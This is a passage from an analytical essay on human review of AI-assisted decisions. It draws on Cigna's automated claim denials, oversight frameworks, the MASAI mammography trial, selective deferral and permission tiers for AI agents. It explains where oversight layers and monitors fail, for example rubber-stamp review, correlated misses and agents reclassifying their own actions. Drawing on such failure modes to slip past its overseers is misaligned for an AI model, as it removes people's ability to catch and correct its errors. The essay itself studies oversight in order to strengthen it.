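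Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. The letter, signed by a Cigna doctor, described the test as not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

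Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it repeatedly declined to give details. It added that these reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

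Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have since sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it broke state insurance rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding.

PXDX supports the claim that a reviewer can make a system look safer than it is. A doctor's signature made an automatically flagged mismatch look like a clinical judgment, and a former official said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. The case provides much less evidence about whether people can check a system's decisions. Nothing in the reporting suggests that these doctors looked for wrong denials and failed to find them. Cigna's process let them sign without opening a file, and a monthly scorecard showed how many cases each had cleared. A supporter of human review could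 fairly say that Cigna's patients never received it. The documents also don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The lawsuit is against the company, so the blame has not fallen only on the doctors who signed.

Review can become nominal without anyone planning it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that this happens in fields open to any submitter, such as patent examination, once the total time needed to review submissions persistently exceeds the time reviewers have. This is a theoretical model without measurements from a real institution. Naito uses it to answer people who would accept nominal review because AI makes fewer mistakes than humans. If volume grows faster than the error rate falls, the number of failures still rises. For example, an AI model that is wrong 4% of the time makes 40 errors in 1,000 letters, while one that is wrong 2% of the time makes 60 errors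 in 3,000.

### Weak review compared with the alternatives

Evidence that review is weak doesn't show that removing it would be safer. Suppose clerks working without AI get 50 of every 1,000 letters wrong, and a supplier offers their office a model that gets 100 wrong. The managers buy it because they expect a reviewing clerk to catch 90 of those, leaving 10. She catches only 40 (and spoils no correct drafts), so the office sends 60 wrong letters. This is more than the 50 it would send without the model, but fewer than the 100 it would send with the model and no review.

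The critics are right that claimants are worse off, because the office now sends 60 wrong letters where it used to send 50, and that the model looked acceptable only because of a mistaken belief in the review. But without the clerk, the office would send 100 wrong letters. So the office shouldn't have bought the model on those terms, and while it keeps the model it should also keep the clerk. Green agrees that removing human oversight and letting algorithms run alone is "certainly not" the answer.

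Human review that is weak today could still improve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the critics' case. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. But they treat this as a design problem that organisations can address through reviewers' skills, tools, time and duties.

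Green accepts that some improvement is likely but calls the amount an open empirical question. He doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, partly for Bainbridge's reasons and partly because studies have found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also thinks the policies lack a clear goal. They are meant to get consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the person, but they don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. This is a serious difficulty because a better screen can't help a clerk decide whether to make an exception if her office hasn't decided when to allow them.

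Green's last reason is that even a perfect reviewer would legitimise systems that are unjust however accurate they are, and he counts police facial recognition among them. This is weaker as an argument about false assurance, because a perfect reviewer would catch the errors, as the public had been assured. Someone who shares Green's judgment would still have good reason to oppose the system.

Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it, instead of following a general rule that a person must oversee it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm should be part of the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright. In other cases, he would give the algorithm a smaller role when the decision calls for more individual judgment or the algorithm is less trustworthy. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need evidence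 that they can, from experiments first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will do the work. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure, in which city departments need the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology.

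The benefits office could have learned from a trial of this kind, before it bought the model, that its clerk would catch 40 errors and not 90. But Green puts the burden of proof mainly on the algorithm. In most cases where the evidence is missing, his default is that people decide alone, even though he cites research in which algorithms made more accurate and fairer predictions than public servants. If the unaided clerks had been getting 150 letters wrong, rejecting the model because there was no trial would have meant 150 wrong letters instead of 60. Green replies in part that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its work in other ways. Testing the unaided clerks on the same letters would also help, because the office could then compare their errors with those left by the model and its reviewer.

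## The view that review works when the organisation is designed for it

A clerk who catches 40 wrong letters when her managers expected 90 may be careless, but she may also have had one minute for each letter, a rent table nobody had updated, and a supervisor who counted how many drafts she cleared. Under those conditions, another clerk would probably do no better.

Some researchers therefore treat oversight as a property of the whole arrangement. They think it depends on the software, the staffing, the incentives and the people who later look for patterns in the errors at least as much as on the person who clicks "approve".

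### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues give the most detailed version of this view. The twenty researchers, from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, developed it from discussions at a seminar in 2025. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having someone sign every letter doesn't by itself make an office's oversight effective.

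Their framework has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, any users and the rules they work under. The oversight layer surrounds it and has its own task, staff, tools and rules. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risks and decide whether to intervene. If they intervene, they then return to monitoring to see what effect it had.

The oversight layer often needs at least three roles. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people review many outputs over days or weeks and change the model, the training or the workflow. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. One person may hold several of these roles.

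One example is an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head. It highlights suspicious regions, estimates the probability of a bleed, moves urgent-looking scans up the radiologist's list and can supply wording for the report.

| Role | Who fills it | What they watch | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the task | Radiologists and emergency clinicians | The scan, the tool's flags, the patient's history | Diagnose, sign the report, alert the stroke team |
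| Real-time oversight | The radiologist writing the report | Disagreement between the tool and her own reading | Override or ignore the tool, ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic oversight | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Clusters of overrides, changes in alert rates, incident reports | Retrain the model, change the protocol, suspend the tool |
| Compliance oversight | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, adverse event reports, negligence claims | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

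Suppose a software update makes the tool miss small bleeds on scans from one of the hospital's machines. A radiologist who notices a missed bleed corrects that patient's report and assumes it was one of the tool's occasional errors. A safety team that sees twelve such corrections in a month, all from the same machine, can spot a pattern that no individual radiologist could have found, however careful she was, and can suspend the tool's use on scans from that machine.

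The safety team still depends heavily on the radiologists. If the radiologists trust the tool and miss the same bleeds it does, the team has no corrections to count and may learn of the problem only from incident reports, after patients have been harmed. A senior radiologist who rereads a sample of scans, including those where everyone agreed, might find the problem sooner.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when a scan never reaches the tool's server and the radiologist reads it unaided. Error detection means recognising a wrong output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means relying on the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so that the two together outperform either alone. A hospital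 that wants synergy has to keep the catch rate high and the false override rate low, and it has to know how well its radiologists do without the tool.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The layers determine who should watch what, but a person in the right place can still be unable to do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. If the benefits clerk approved the letter with last year's rent figure, the absence of any one of these conditions would be enough to explain the mistake.

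| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the review fails without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference | She flags the figure, but the software sends the letter anyway |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | She has only last year's rent table, so the figure looks right |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | It is her three-hundredth draft of the day, and she can no longer take in what she reads |
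| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | She sees the mistake but lets it go, because her supervisor ranks clerks by letters cleared |

The same conditions help explain what went wrong at Cigna. Its doctors could apparently have refused to sign a denial, so they had some causal power. They had no epistemic access, because they spent only 1.2 seconds on a claim. They could have opened the files, but a monthly scorecard of cases cleared gave them a reason not to, so an explanation button on their screens would have changed very little.

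Sterz and colleagues add that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. This gives a rough test for Elish's worry that reviewers take the blame for systems they barely control. The clerk with the outdated table wasn't responsible for the wrong letter, but the clerk who saw the mistake and let it go was. The driver in the Uber crash is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer lacks self-control if overseeing self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't help letting her mind wander. That would excuse a driver whose mind had wandered, but it is much less clear that it excuses one who was streaming a television programme.

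The four conditions describe an individual reviewer, but ten of the sixteen factors that Sterz and colleagues list as helping or hindering her belong to the design of the system or her working environment. These include ways to intervene, time pressure and whether she can think independently (for example, by judging the case before she sees the AI's answer). The other six are individual factors, but they include training, which her employer provides, and exhaustion, which it can do a good deal to reduce.

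Some of these factors are difficult to get right. A duty to explain her decisions may make an overseer more attentive, but if she must file a report after every override, she may let a doubtful output stand. Combining roles can also cause trouble. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. These duties conflict if the only correction available is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The radiologist in the CT example has a similar problem, because she must finish reports on time and also slow down when the tool looks wrong.

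The EU's AI Act covers these conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues find that its oversight provisions address causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but include little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. If they are right, a supplier could warn a clerk about automation bias while her employer still gives her an incentive to approve quickly.

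### Building distrust into the institution

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and proposes that institutions plan for both. An organisation could instead try to meet the four conditions by choosing good people and supporting them, but this relies on a more hopeful view of overseers.

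The idea comes from democratic theory. People have better grounds to trust officials when voters can remove a government and courts can overturn its decisions. Laux wants similar safeguards for AI oversight, and distinguishes overseers who help make a decision, such as a clerk who approves a draft, from those who correct it afterwards, such as an auditor who reads the logs. Either kind may be incompetent or badly motivated, so adding an auditor doesn't remove the need for safeguards.

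Laux suggests six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. A benefits office might apply them by asking clerks for written reasons, appointing auditors for fixed terms and having two people decide each refusal. It could also bar clerks from auditing their own letters, let claimants appeal to a tribunal and publish its error rates. It would need to ask for reasons for some approvals as well as rejections, or else approving would become the easier choice.

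Laux designed these principles mainly for public institutions and doesn't claim that they make AI risk-free, but they do directly address the problem of false assurance. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told a human was in the loop, which supports the critics' claim that a reviewer's presence is reassuring. Published error rates would let claimants check whether that reassurance was justified.

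In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) shift attention further from the reviewer. They were responding to a debate about autonomous weapons in which campaigners and diplomats called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. In the earlier example, a claimant's back pay pushed her March income over the limit. The office has that limit so that its money goes to people who need it. If its system can't distinguish back pay from a rise in salary, it fails to track that reason, even if a clerk signs the refusal.

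Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation, who needn't be the reviewer. A Cigna denial might be traceable to the executive whose team built the list, even though a different doctor's name was on the letter.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. Anyone who believes that every claimant deserves a person's consideration will find this account too permissive, because a well-designed automatic system might satisfy it. The account is also stricter than the usual rules about review, because adding a clerk would not make a system that ignores the relevant reasons meet the conditions.

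### Redesigning the interface for eight tutors

Most of this is theory, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) ran a field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. That comes to at least 480 reviews over twelve weeks, in a course where students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant.

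The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. At the first workshop the tutors described the work as repetitive, remote from the students and of doubtful use. In week nine the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | How it went |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control, and some found the work more stimulating |
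| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but they wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | They had little need of it, though one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a mistake | It allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |
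| New assistant behaviour | Changed the assistant's instructions in line with the tutors' feedback | Tutors liked seeing an effect, but it happened only once |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery (roughly, how well they understood the task and their effect on it), and the eighth gave the same rating. However, all but one rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower. The researchers suggest that peer sharing may have made the tutors notice what was missing.

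The tutors also remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it affect students, so it changed the assistant only once in three months. The tutors therefore had very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and a better interface could not have given them more.

A deeper problem was that nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Tutors noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show overseers where they disagree and help them discuss it, but someone in charge has to choose the standard. Green found the same gap in government policies that don't specify when a reviewer should depart from the algorithm.

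The study supports only modest conclusions. Eight tutors on one course used the new interface for about three weeks, all six changes were introduced together, and the end of term may have made any extra work feel heavier. More importantly for review, the researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The study therefore doesn't establish that a more pleasant job keeps reviewers attentive, though it may well do so.

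### Evidence, cost and responsibility

Faas and colleagues observe that most earlier research on oversight work offers design requirements without testing them. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the CT example, but members of their own group filled it in. This is some evidence that people can use the template to think through an arrangement, but almost no evidence that a hospital using it would miss fewer bleeds. The agreement among researchers is also less independent than it looks, because Markus Langer and Kevin Baum co-authored all three of the works by Sterz, Gaube and Faas and their colleagues.

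When reviewers miss errors, a defender of this view can always reply that the organisation designed the review badly, so the view risks explaining away every failure. To avoid this, an organisation has to state in advance what it expects its arrangement to achieve and then measure the result, for instance by placing known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Sterz and colleagues accept that considerable empirical research is needed to work out which factors support which conditions. They say they left terms such as "sufficient" vague on purpose because contexts differ. A person overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing university admissions may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. That is a fair defence of a general definition, but it doesn't help an office work out how much causal power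 or knowledge is enough, which they leave open.

Layers also cost money. Suppose one clerk reads 480 letters a day at a minute each, and a senior colleague rereads 5% of them at ten minutes each. Rereading those 24 letters takes four hours, which increases the paid staff time by half. Spending those four hours on the original review instead would give every letter another thirty seconds. Rereading a sample is probably better for discovering that every draft uses the wrong rent table, while the extra time is probably better for catching one-off mistakes. Gaube and colleagues don't estimate the cost of their layers. They say that organisations can leave out parts of the template that don't apply to them, and that keeping oversight effective requires deliberate investment in training and skills. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents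 interact, and that such systems may need limits set before deployment.

Spreading oversight over several people can also leave nobody in particular responsible for it. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, writing down the roles in the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. They count this as a success because it showed that the roles needed clearer definition. Sterz and colleagues add that if two people both had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm, both are responsible for it. This helps to decide whom to blame afterwards, but it doesn't stop either of them from assuming that the other has checked. In the CT example, a senior radiologist, a safety team and a system designer may all see the same run of missed bleeds, so the hospital needs to name in advance which of them must suspend the tool.

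## The view that people should review fewer items and machines the rest

On this view, people should review fewer items and spend longer on each, while software handles or pre-checks the rest. Every layer of review draws on the same limited attention, so an organisation that asks people to check everything may get only shallow checks.

Breast screening is an example of the shortage. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that they interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and that programmes are short of radiologists.

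Reviewers can catch more errors by checking fewer items if software selects those items well. Suppose the clerk in the benefits office reads 480 letters a day at a minute each and catches 40% of the wrong ones. If she read only 48, at ten minutes each, she might catch 80% of the wrong letters among them. She would then catch more errors than before if software selected 48 letters that included more than half of the wrong ones. If they included 70%, she would catch 56% of the total. If the 48 were chosen at random, they would include about a tenth of the wrong letters, and she would catch only about 8% of the total.

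The view depends on how well the software sorts cases. It also does not answer the moral argument for having people review every case, since no person considers the cases that the software releases.

### When to send an item to a person

Selective deferral is a rule for deciding which items a person should see. The system sends an item to a person when

AI's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

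where expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. In the made-up figures below, the clerk's time costs £5 a letter.

| Letter | AI's chance of error | Clerk's chance of error | Harm of an error | AI's expected loss | Clerk's expected loss plus £5 | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine renewal | 1% | 1% | £300 | £3 | £8 | Release it |
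| Award with irregular income | 20% | 4% | £300 | £60 | £17 | Send it to the clerk |
| Award based on an illegible payslip | 30% | 30% | £300 | £90 | £95 | Release it |
| Refusal | 1% | 0.5% | £3,000 | £30 | £20 | Send it to the clerk |

The refusal goes to the clerk even though the AI is 99% sure of it, because a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm. The illegible payslip shows why an AI's doubt is not by itself a good reason to involve a person. The clerk can't read the payslip either, so her review costs £5 and removes no errors. (The office should really ask the claimant for a better copy, which is an option the rule leaves out.)

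The rule depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated, so that if the AI gives a group of letters a 1% chance of error, about 1% of them are wrong. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 renewals a 1% chance of error, but 8% are wrong. The office expects 10 wrong letters and £3,000 of harm but gets 80 and £24,000. If the office had known the true rate, it would have sent all 1,000 to the clerk, at a total cost of £8,000.

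Overconfidence is also hard to detect, because the 80 wrong letters are among those that nobody reads. Underconfidence is easier to notice, because the clerk gets a queue of letters with hardly any errors. Having her also read a random sample of the released letters can help catch overconfidence. A sample of 50 would contain about four wrong letters, compared with at most one if the AI's figures were right.

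The rule comes from machine-learning research on "learning to defer". *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem, in which the training loss includes the human expert's decisions. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which assigns each item to the classifier or the expert. The training data include samples of the expert's decisions, so the system can learn which items the expert handles well.

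The team's mistakes are hard to minimise directly in training, so researchers minimise a more convenient substitute. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute is "consistent", meaning that minimising it leads to the same classifier and rejector as minimising the mistakes themselves. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) credits them with the first consistent substitute for this problem. It also notes that the expert probably knows things the classifier doesn't, and so may outperform even the best possible classifier.

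The earlier argument from context applies to this method too, because the rejector works from the same data as the classifier. It can learn that the clerk does better on files with irregular income, but it has no record that a particular claimant explained her back pay at the front desk. It also learns from the clerk's past decisions, which may be a poor guide if the office changes her workload.

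### The MASAI mammography trial

The best test of triage so far is MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10, and that score determined how many radiologists read the examination.

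| Risk score | Radiologists | What the software showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Roughly the top 1% | Two | The same, plus a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the researchers told them to turn on the marks only at the end of each reading. Hernström and colleagues showed the score deliberately, hoping that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and that a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. They call this a "beneficial bias".

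The trial's primary outcome, interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, and they include cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

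| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

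The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is a very good result for triage. The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive than Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", suggests. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

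AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Standard reading might have found some of the other 65 at a later round, and finding them sooner would be a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others might never have harmed the woman, and chance may account for part of the gap. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which are the most likely to be harmless. But they accept that nine additional intermediate-grade cases could add to overdiagnosis.

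In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software reduced the number of second readings. When it failed to process 342 examinations, those women got standard care. The trial therefore didn't test the boldest version of the view, in which people never see some of the items. The equivalent in the benefits office would be for one clerk to read every letter and a second to read the riskiest, so the trial offers little support for an office that wants to send most of its letters unread.

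The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effects of the visible scores and marks. The radiologists didn't follow the software blindly, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite being told to recall nearly all of them. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and they worked in one region with one brand of scanner and one AI product, so a programme with less experienced readers might get a different result.

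### AI critics that comment before a person judges

An AI critic also pre-checks work, but it doesn't determine who sees it. In 2024, OpenAI built an early example, CriticGPT, which wrote comments on ChatGPT's code to help human trainers find bugs. *PRAIM Studie* describes a "safety net" in German breast screening that prompts radiologists to review a decision they have made. They can accept or reject its suggestion.

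The largest randomised study of an AI critic took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with 11,603 submissions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on researchers' reviews of each other's papers. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could privately suggest making vague criticisms specific, point out parts of the paper the reviewer had overlooked, or suggest rephrasing unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

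Two language models drafted the suggestions separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth formatted the rest. The system then ran automatic tests and posted only feedback that passed. The whole process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. That figure overstates the system's typical effect, because Thakkar and colleagues drew the pairs from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Across all reviews, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference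 that was not statistically significant.

Some revisions improved the reviews. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This made the review longer and more useful, but the added ideas came from the software.

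Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers judged papers more accurately. Their system rarely commented on misunderstandings, because they required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the mistake. This was a sensible precaution against false comments, but it means the study mostly tested whether AI can make reviews clearer and provides much less evidence that an AI critic helps people catch errors.

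More recent studies haven't filled that gap. At the AI conference AAAI-26, software wrote full reviews of its own. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These are opinions from people who chose to answer, some of whom were judging reviews of their own papers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) is closer in subject to the ICLR study, but it also relies on a questionnaire about how people perceived the feedback.

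### Permission tiers for software agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions to finish one task, and a person who had to approve each one might as well do the task herself. Organisations can sort the actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they are to undo. If it gave an agent access to its case system, the benefits office might set these tiers.

| Action | Rule |
| --- | --- |
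| Read the file of the claimant it is working on | The agent proceeds |
| Save a draft letter | The agent proceeds, and the system keeps a log and the earlier version |
| Send a routine award letter | The system holds the letter for an hour so that a clerk can stop it |
| Stop a payment or change bank details | A clerk approves each action first |
| Delete records or change its own permissions | The system blocks it |

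These tiers are a rough form of selective deferral. They depend on the harm an action could do, not on the AI's confidence in the particular case, so an overconfident agent can't stop a payment on its own. This wastes some review, because a clerk has to approve even the obviously correct changes. The office loses the protection if it lets the agent decide which tier an action belongs to.

Sorting actions individually can miss harm that comes from combining them. Reading a file is harmless and sending a letter usually is too, but an agent that puts one claimant's details into another's letter has leaked private data without taking any action in the top tiers. If the tiers are too strict, a clerk who gets fifty requests an hour may approve them out of habit, which brings back the shallow review that the tiers were supposed to prevent.

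### Flow-by-Flow

All these arrangements assume that the organisation can keep up with the items it sends to people, which may not be true in the open-submission fields that Naito describes. If the review time needed grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the overload.

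Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, limits what reaches reviewers without judging whether any of it is good. It has three parts:

1. A score estimates how much work a submission will cause from things that software can count. For a patent application these might be claims, pages and references, each divided by the usual number in the field. An application with twice the usual number of all three scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
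2. A cap limits the total time reviewers spend, for instance to 100 hours a week. Work they don't finish waits until the next week.
3. Anyone who exceeds the score threshold or a personal allowance of submissions must pay for each extra submission in their own time.

To show that the third part is possible, Naito describes people waiting at an office that checks their identity. With a base wait of two hours, a submission at eight times the threshold would require a sixteen-hour wait. He doesn't recommend this, partly because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away, but argues that a fee would let rich submitters buy up the reviewers' time.

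In Naito's simulation, the full design delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. If submitters learn to game the score within about six years, this advantage disappears in most runs. The input ranges are assumptions, because nobody has tried the design. Naito considers the limit on submissions per person more robust than the score. Even with all three parts in place, half of the demand exceeds capacity by the tenth year in the median run, which would leave many submitters waiting a long time or turned away.

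Flow-by-Flow therefore supports having people review fewer items, but not having machines review the rest. Naito objects that an AI checker makes mistakes too, so someone must check it. Taken literally, this objection applies equally to human reviewers, who also make mistakes, and an office can measure a program's misses on a sample just as it can measure a clerk's. His argument about accountability is stronger. Someone who signs off a decision because an untested program approved it is certifying work that nobody has reviewed.

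The proposal would work badly in a benefits office. Naito himself says that limits are much harder to justify where people have a right of access, as they do to a court. Claimants with complicated lives also tend to have long files, so a score based on page counts would delay some of the people who most need a decision.

### When both checkers miss the same errors

A program and a person who check the same work have the same problem as two people verifying a biometric match: the second check adds little if both make the same mistakes. If each misses 40% of errors, both miss 16% when their misses are independent and 40% when their misses are identical. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share m of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

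m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 0.4 and ρ at 0.5, that is 28%.

Different stages of a review workflow are likely to miss some of the same errors. If a model drafts a letter using last year's rent table and then checks the letter against the same table, it will probably approve it. A clerk who sees the model's approval before she starts may look less carefully at the letters the model wrongly approved.

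Overlap between the software's misses and a human reviewer's does less harm in triage than in a second check. Suppose software releases 40 of every 100 wrong letters unread, and the clerk would miss 40 if she read them all. If these are the same 40, triage loses nothing, because she would have missed them anyway. If her misses are independent of the software's, she would have caught 24 of the 40 it released, so triage lowers her total from 60 to 36. Spending more time on each letter may help her catch more, but never more than the 60 that reach her. An office that uses software for triage should therefore worry most about errors that a person would have caught easily, and one that uses it as a second check should worry about errors that both would miss.

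Supporters of the view can reply that organisations could reduce the overlap by giving the two checkers different information. A simple program that looks up this year's rent allowance will catch mistakes that a second reading by the same model won't. People can also work without seeing the AI's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it, and this worked better than conventional reading. In MASAI, radiologists saw the score, which was meant to direct their attention better but made their reading less independent.

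Supporters can also point out that human checkers tend to make the same mistakes, as when two radiologists with similar training miss the same faint tumours. The fair comparison is therefore between a person plus software and two people. The MASAI trial is encouraging on that comparison, since replacing most second readings with software didn't detectably increase interval cancers.

A less reassuring result from MASAI is that AI-supported reading found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 under standard reading. This could happen if the software gave some of these cancers low scores and the only radiologist, seeing the scores, agreed, so that both missed them. But the difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that doesn't support the idea that lobular cancers get low scores. They also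 mention a Spanish study that found fewer lobular cancers with AI, though its numbers were also small.

Screening programmes can investigate this because many of the cancers that everyone missed eventually cause symptoms and appear in a cancer registry. A benefits office has no such registry, and a claimant who receives £20 a week too little may never find out. The office therefore has to search for errors that both its software and its clerks missed, for example by having someone calculate a random sample of awards from the original documents without seeing the AI's answer.

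## Does adding a reviewer make decisions more accurate?

All four views rely partly on a belief about whether human review makes a decision more likely to be right. That depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong before the review, because a reviewer can improve accuracy only by correcting wrong outputs, and she can also make correct ones wrong.

### The break-even error rate

The condition for the ten letters, that a reviewer must fix more errors than she adds, also sets a break-even point for the AI's error rate. Let e be that error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. If she properly corrects every error she catches, the error rate after review is

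e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is less than e, which gives the break-even condition:

e > f / (c + f)

Suppose a benefits clerk catches 60% of wrong letters and spoils 1% of correct ones. Her break-even point, the initial error rate at which she fixes as many letters as she spoils, is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.64%.

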